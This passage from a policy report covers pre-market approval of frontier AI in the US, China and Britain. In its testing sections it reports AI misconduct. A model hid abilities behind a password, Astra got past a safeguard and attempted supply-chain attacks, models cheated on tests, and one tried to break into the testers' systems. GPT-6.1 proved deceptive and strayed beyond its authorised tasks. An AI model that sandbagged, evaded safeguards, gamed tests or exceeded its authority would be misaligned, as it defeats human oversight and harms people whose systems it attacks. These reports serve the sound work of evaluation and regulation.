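Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI models. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could learn to detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. Testers could also learn more if companies let them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Meanwhile, regulators could learn what they need to measure through lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting, much as American drug law developed over decades from inspection into approval. National differences need not lead to a race to the bottom,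 since European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but raised their standards towards the American ones.

The two acknowledge that learning by experience will come too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

### Permission to train and permission to release

*Certified Safe* describes a possible full approval system for AI. It borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, than from the FDA. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would cover any model whose developer planned to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. When the proposal appeared in 2024, no known model had been trained with that many.

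| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | The amount of computing it expects to use | Whether the project needs certification |
| Before training | The model's design, a training schedule, forecasts of its abilities, and plans for safety and security | Whether training may begin |
| During training | Regular test results and a plan for the final experiments | Whether to pause training, and what the developer must show before release |
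| Before release | Experimental results, arguments based on them, and full access to the model | Whether the developer may release the model, and for which uses |
| After release | Further tests, reports of incidents and notice of safety retraining | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate, or impose a fine |

Before training, the developer would forecast how well the model would perform at several points during the run. If it did much better than forecast, the regulator could demand stronger security or stop the training. For example, the regulator might stop training a model that matched the best existing ones after only a third of its run and was still improving fast. The developer would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high would mean paying for unnecessary precautions and forecasting too low could lead to a pause.

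While training continued, the two sides would write a certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet. The FAA's lists are specific. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. A public chatbot might similarly have to keep its rate of biased answers below a set figure, and a model that could use websites on its own would face additional rules.

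The developer would then run the agreed experiments, using methods that bring out the model's most dangerous behaviour. If no single score could answer a question, the developer would present a structured argument based on several results. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments on the model, preferably without revealing which ones. The regulator's certificate would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. These limits would also apply to use by the developer's own staff, which existing laws only partly cover.

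*Certified Safe* also proposes a way to handle frequent updates, at least for safety fixes. A developer that wanted to retrain a released model to remove a danger would notify the regulator, which would have some of the tests rerun while people kept using the model. An update that improved many abilities at once would be harder to handle this way, because any of the earlier test results might no longer hold.

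### What could defeat the design

The proposal grades 12 possible obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval could fail unless much more work is done on them. One is that a developer might win approval for one model and then deploy another, or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. Volkswagen did something comparable when it fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators learned this from an employee. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their abilities unless a user enters a password. *Certified Safe* suggests technical checks on the model's identity and protection for whistleblowers, but does not consider the problem solved.

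Two other deep obstacles are that regulators do not yet know how to write a complete list of requirements or how to test reliably whether a model meets each one. Carpenter and Ezell identified both gaps, and detailed paperwork will not fill them. A long list could even create false confidence if it left out an important harm.

The computing threshold is another weakness, because training becomes cheaper each year. The proposal cites a forecast that the cost of building a model with the abilities expected at the threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, applications would multiply, and better training methods would still let some dangerous models fall below it. Raising the threshold would let more of the dangerous models avoid review.

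The last serious obstacle is delay, which could make the United States lose its lead in AI. *Certified Safe* proposes to limit delay by planning the tests during training and reviewing results as they arrive. It treats secret training and the effect on small companies as lesser problems, because officials can find the large data centres that such training requires and the government could subsidise small companies.

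*Certified Safe* praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication. That count excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after Boeing withheld information about a flight-control system. Even an experienced regulator with detailed rules can therefore approve a dangerous product if it relies too much on the manufacturer for information.

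The proposal also has no equivalent of the FDA's review of whether a drug works. Its requirements cover safety and security, but not whether a model is useful. A drug reviewer can accept a known risk because the patient stands to benefit. An AI regulator that considered only risk would have little reason to do the same, so it would be more likely to block a model that would have done more good than harm.

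### The White House borrows the comparison

The idea reached the White House in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May that the administration was considering an executive order on new models. He wanted models that might create security weaknesses to be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

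Taken literally, the remark would have meant pre-market approval, but the administration soon retreated. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played it down. A leaked draft of the order made cooperation voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

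Trump signed another version of the order on 2 June, according to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said this version was not an "FDA for AI" either, because it expressly ruled out a new licensing system, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported.

Görgen saw a further difference in who would do the testing. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations and must defend its decisions in court, while the May draft assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service. Secrecy may be necessary when a test reveals how to attack a computer network, but it also keeps outside researchers, customers and other developers from learning much from the results. Spreading that knowledge was the benefit of drug approval that the AI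 Now Institute most wanted to copy.

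## China's registration of AI services before public launch

In practice, a company in China cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials have tested it and accepted its paperwork. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content. China's system is the one large system that works like pre-market approval for public AI services, although the written rules describe only a security assessment and a filing.

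The filing system began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news a person sees. Rules from March 2022 gave companies ten working days after launch to report their algorithms. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and applied the same procedure to generative AI. The measures do not require companies to wait for a response to their filing before launching.

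Officials themselves added the requirement that developers wait for acceptance before launch. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructed the process from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. Scholars had disagreed about whether it was registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought it closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for services aimed at the public. A developer that gets no response has to keep waiting, whereas before 1962 a drug company could start selling if the FDA did not respond.

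### Who has to file

The registration duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". These include ordinary chatbots and image generators, even when customers use them through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Some of Bit Wise's contacts said officials had also applied the duty to products meant only for businesses.

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these rules. Military research and overseas services are also exempt, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

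A company that offers a generative AI service to the public usually files twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and a generative AI filing with the CAC's provincial office. Bit Wise found that the algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the generative AI filing involved repeated testing. A company that only connects its product to a model already on file needs a simpler local registration.

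### The developer's own tests

The application includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 explains how to prepare much of this. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which all make AI models, among the drafting organisations.

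The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. Another 12 cover commercial wrongs and violations of people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance. The standard's suggested testing method has three parts:

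| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90 percent of answers |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

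Under the third test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A model that refused 16 of 300 permitted questions would fail.

The 90 percent mark is an average across all the risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions, the minimum for one risk, concern the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5 percent.

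Companies must also check their training data and reject any source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The suggested method is to block at least 10,000 keywords and update the list weekly.

ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes an earlier version of these requirements as not legally binding, but likely to become binding in practice. Developers, or agencies they choose, run the tests. These tests would be a weak check on their own, for the reason the AI Now Institute gave about red teaming, but Chinese officials also test the model.

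### Official review and the time it takes

The company gives the provincial CAC test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies did this testing for the CAC. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC does not publish its own test questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be central to the tests.

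The application then goes to the national level. Mercedes-Benz took this route with an in-car assistant built on a model from Douyin. Beijing municipal officials recommended it for filing, and several national authorities then reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Provinces may differ in how much testing they do. Some sources told Bit Wise that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents.

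ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for a local registration. Both ranges could understate the delay for difficult cases. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always revise its model and reapply, but some may keep doing so for a long time, and the government publishes only the successful filings.

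Officials now clear far more services than they did at first. The Decoder counted just over 40 approved models in the system's first six months. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services in total by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. The earlier figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

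| Period | Services filed | Average per month | Total filed by the end | Total local registrations by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 955 |

The monthly rate is now about two and a half times that of 2024, but applicants may not be waiting less. The CAC may have hired more reviewers or be looking at each service less closely. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full process for riskier models.

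Companies generally don't face a wait of several months for each update. ChinaTalk found that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. The national standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update and keep a record of it. Developers can therefore improve a model quickly once the first version has passed, but officials may never test the version that people are using.

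### Orders and penalties after launch

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, retrain the model to prevent it, and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must restrict or cut off their access, keep records and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. Each public application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, which makes an unregistered service easier to spot.

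The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Officials first apply the penalties for violations in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Police penalties and criminal prosecution are also possible. The CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

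Victims may also seek damages. Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* examines an opinion of the Supreme People's Court that bases liability for generative AI software on fault. In its official commentary, the court expects more care from developers and providers as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a physical body.

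### Forbidden content and catastrophic risk

The 31 risks don't include help with making a biological weapon, skill at breaking into computers or a model's escape from human control. Some overlap with these dangers, since a rule against promoting terrorism, for example, might catch instructions for an attack. But the test counts answers that contain forbidden content, and doesn't measure how much a model would help a capable attacker. An average pass mark of 90 percent is also unsuited to dangers where one bad answer could cause serious harm.

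China's AI rules have emphasised content from the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of all three of the country's main rules on algorithms and AI, but noted that they also protected workers and consumers. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* gives a similar assessment of the 2024 draft of the testing standard. The final version added more detail on personal information and copyright.

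Official concern about other dangers has since grown. The law firm MoFo describes the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025 and again in September 2026, as a list of risks with recommended measures. The 2026 version also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

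On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Wang Ruomeng, a senior official there, said that developers would have to do more to manage risks and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To limit the cost, Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision, as ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported.

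Standards of that kind could cover training and internal use, which the filing system now leaves out. So far, the change consists only of recommendations and promises, and the published tests for a filing still focus on content. Officials may check for other dangers in their own unpublished tests, but Bit Wise found no sign of this in 2024.

### Open-weight releases and export controls

The Interim Measures have no separate procedure for publishing a model's weights. They apply when someone offers a service to the public in mainland China, so a business that adapts an open-weight model for a public chatbot has to file, while a person who runs the model privately does not.

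Chinese leaders have encouraged the open release of model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open release helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to popular models and lets banks and government offices run AI without depending on a foreign company. Officials could have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of its powerful Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

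Some Chinese scholars want limits on the release of open models. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers file basic open models, put frontier ones through a security assessment and, in principle, keep models that affect national security closed. Huang Li would ban publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. An engineer at the developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale. This argument is weaker for a criminal group that can rent the computing power.

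In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal also requires advance registration of some exports until the final list is ready.

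DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television. These controls come closer than the filing system to reviewing a model for dangerous abilities before release. But they are meant to control what leaves China, and would do little about a dangerous model used within the country.

Some developers have begun to limit their own releases. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, and that DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

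### Fast development under a veto over speech

Registration has not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 on a prominent ranking for one type of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A study cited by ifeng found that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over a year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind, which he blamed on a shortage of computing power. His estimate looks too pessimistic after Kimi K3.

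This is weak evidence that a review for catastrophic risk would burden companies as little. China's system doesn't regulate training, requires no new filing for most updates and mainly tests what a model will say. A regulator that tested every major version for dangerous abilities would impose a different kind of delay. The existing system may also have drawbacks that don't show up in a ranking of models. Bit Wise suggested that companies might concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad first, to avoid the wait at home.

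The objection about speech has stronger support because it follows from the tests. Officials can keep a chatbot from the public until its answers about politics satisfy them, and a phrase such as "harming the national image" gives them wide discretion. If officials keep asking a company for changes, it may never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge. Their control is incomplete, since The Decoder reported an experiment in which approved Chinese models still discussed sensitive subjects. But every developer that wants a mass market in China has a strong reason to censor its model before officials ask.

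Fast development and political control are compatible in China because a company can make a model better at programming while restricting its answers about the government. Another country could copy the test accounts and repeated rounds of testing without the censorship, but it would need to limit the tests by law to specific dangers and require the regulator to give reasons for any refusal, which a court could review.

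## Voluntary government testing before release in the United States and Britain

In the United States and Britain, government testers see a new model before release only if its developer agrees. No law in either country requires a developer to wait for officials before launching a chatbot, whereas developers in China must.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

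Neither body can make a company hand over a model, wait for the results or act on them. Developers decide how much time the testers get. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. That broke an agreement made at a summit in November 2023, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*.

### What the testers measure

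Much of AISI's published work concerns hacking. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide text behind a security flaw, and the model must exploit the flaw to reach the text. In a cyber range, the model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model continued earlier models' steady improvement on the challenges and did significantly better than them on the simulated attacks.

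In spring 2026 AISI published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as breaking codes, attacking websites and working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview had passed 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

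AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges. According to a blogger's summary, ypyl's *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts but failed to complete one on a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had completed the attack on the company network before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the simulated network had no active defences.

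These results show that GPT-5.5 could link many steps of an attack without help. They are weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a real company, which may have staff and software watching for intruders. The sample is also small, and two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6 to 50 percent.

A regulator deciding on release would also have to weigh the model's safeguards and who could use it. AISI did not have to do so for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI decided whether to release it.

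### Why a test can miss a danger

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be dangerous. If it has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, it will fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time, but an attacker who lets it try 100 times will almost certainly succeed. Testers can reduce this problem by running more attempts where the results are least certain. AISI has released a tool that does this and stops testing once an estimate is stable.

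The choice of test setting also matters. GPT-6 Astra appeared better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation OpenAI ran using more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's programming work. OpenAI flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, Astra had changed a script to get past a safeguard, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

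AISI tested Astra in a different simulation and reported on 28 September 2026 that the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in ordinary office work and worse in an unusual situation. A reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have missed AISI's result, which is a good argument for outside testing. But AISI's simulation was also only one setting, and Astra may behave differently in others.

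OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for Astra that the model can recognise when it is being tested, which limits what the company can learn from its own tests of the model's behaviour.

Models also cheat on tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions, which GPT-5.6 Sol did most often. A model that finds the answer online may score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI thought the attempt might have worked against weaker defences. In October AISI described the changes it had made to secure its tests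 and the work that remained.

Tests also become outdated. AISI found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Once most models can solve the hardest tasks in a test, testers can no longer tell from the scores which model is the most dangerous, and they have to build harder tasks.

### How Executive Order 14409 would work

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created another route for testing alongside CAISI's. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

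The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has only a consulting role in setting up the scheme. The officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

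This definition leaves out dangers unrelated to hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

A developer that joined the scheme could ask the government whether a model it was building qualified. If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners". The administration had planned 90 days, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still meet the order's terms.

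Just Security points out that the order counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to give a model to selected companies. Many news reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to these trusted partners on 1 September, officials could have access from 2 August. The order sets no date for a later public release, so the model could in principle stay with the government and the trusted partners indefinitely.

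The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order gives secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access, but does not define a trusted partner. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of help from covered models. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Defenders could therefore use a powerful model to repair their systems before attackers get access to it, which is a sensible reason for a staged release.

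If a developer counted Britain's AISI as one of its trusted partners, American officials would see the model first, and AISI might have to wait up to 30 days.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order anyway, because the order invokes no law that would allow it and courts would quickly block a permit system without such a law.

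The disclaimer covers only section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves any powers that other laws give government agencies, so an agency could still restrict a model under one of those laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 60 days or treated the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

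Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time.

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the limited preview of 26 June, which they had requested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, describes the partners as vetted by the government, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their names.

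On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Although the delay was short, OpenAI had no agreed procedure or deadline to rely on, because the agencies had not yet finished the framework for such cases.

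A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was ready but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, which could give them an advantage over smaller rivals. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The White House did not publish the framework either, although it is not classified.

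The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite that agreement, the administration had declined to produce key documents by early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government can easily justify keeping the test questions secret, since developers who saw them could train their models to pass. Secrecy about the rest of the framework is much harder to justify. Disclosing how long a review may last, who can become a trusted partner and how a developer can dispute a finding would not help attackers.

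### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Critics with very different politics, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, have called this a licensing system. Cato (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary scheme would really be involuntary. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 preview answered whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was adopting a policy for the whole industry.

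The table compares GPT-5.6's release with pre-market approval of the kind used for drugs.

| Under pre-market approval | In the case of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids sale without permission | OpenAI accepted a request, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| Officials examine the product before sale | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities |
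| Officials make an explicit decision | Axios reported a green light |
| Companies know what evidence they must provide | The government had published no standard |
| A company can challenge a refusal | OpenAI had no formal refusal to challenge |

If the United States had required licences for AI models, an open launch on 26 June would have been illegal. Without that requirement, OpenAI could have gone ahead unless officials used another legal power to stop it, and they had just used such a power against a competitor. The Center for American Progress argues that this threat meant OpenAI could hardly refuse the request. That is plausible, although a company might also cooperate because it wants government contracts or shares the concern about cyberattacks.

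The arrangement worked much like a licence for GPT-5.6, but it is less clear that the United States now has a licensing system. One preview and one forced withdrawal took place before the framework was ready, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether later models needed similar approval. The claim that the country has a licensing system would look weaker if a developer openly ignored a request and the government did nothing.

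The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It accepts that the disclaimer rules out an "FDA for AI", but argues that any workable compulsory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. Congress could later attach a legal duty to it. This is a fair point about hacking, but the benchmark would have to cover other dangers before it could support a general approval system.

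An informal licence also lacks protections that a formal one can provide, such as the FDA's written reasons for turning down a drug. When officials make a private request, the company and the public may not learn what they objected to. Chinese developers may never receive a formal refusal either, but they have a published standard to work to. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this discretion to favour one company over another, or to demand changes to what a model tells people about politics, but it offers no evidence that this has happened with a model's release. It does not oppose all government intervention, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

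### A model that OpenAI held back itself

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

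The classified benchmark, as the executive order describes it, would not have measured either problem. A company can test for anything that worries it and can stop a release without having to show legal authority. It also knows its own model best, and in this respect OpenAI's decision supports Shavell's argument for leaving precautions to the party with the most information.

According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model even though it judged that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at this threshold can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

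OpenAI wrote these standards and can change them. It also chooses the tests and bears the cost of a delay, which gives it a reason to accept a borderline result. The decision on GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI's tests can lead it to shelve a model, but outsiders cannot judge from one case whether its standards are strict enough. Another developer might have released a similar model, and neither CAISI nor AISI could have prevented that.

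### The ten gaps in Britain's system

The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these weaknesses on 13 October 2026, when it heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

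In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's research but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". Cooperation with developers does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents. If AISI considers a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, nothing obliges the developer to act.

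The report identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, which fall at different points in a model's life:

| When the gap matters | What the committee found missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| Before release | Legal powers to get access to models; independent checks of safety claims; controls on training, containment and internal use; evidence of safety before release; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
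| During deployment | Compulsory incident reports; powers to restrict or halt a model |
| After harm | Liability, and ways for victims to obtain redress |
| Throughout | Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk; protection for whistleblowers |

The committee wants the government to close all ten gaps. On access, that means giving the state a legal power to examine models, which AISI can now do only with companies' consent. This power would deal with the problem MPs found in 2024, but would not by itself let the government block a release.

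With a power to restrict or halt deployment, the government could stop a model in which AISI found a serious danger, even if the company disagreed, instead of relying on persuasion. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Parliament would still have to settle how much evidence an order requires and how a company could appeal. Without those rules, companies in Britain could face the same uncertainty that OpenAI faced in June.

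On liability, the committee considers the present means of redress inadequate and suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, along with a set of digital rights with remedies for people whose rights a company violates. Depending on how Parliament wrote the duty, a regulator could fine a developer for neglecting precautions before anyone was hurt, and a victim could rely on the same neglect in a claim for damages. The remaining proposals are targeted rules for known risks, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The committee thinks each of these approaches has limits if used alone.

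Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so British powers would address only part of the problem. An order could keep British customers from using a model that runs on a company's servers, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against a British hospital. The committee gives particular attention to Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt and which no British order could recall.

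Compulsion might also reduce some of the goodwill companies have toward AISI. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible and wants to protect that cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A company that now shares extra information with friendly researchers might share only the legal minimum with a regulator. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping AISI as the tester and giving another body the power to stop a model, though a developer would know that its answers could still be used against it.

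### The Prime Minister's four principles

In a letter of 23 September, before the report appeared, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee only that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026). The closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions from senior MPs, including Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee.

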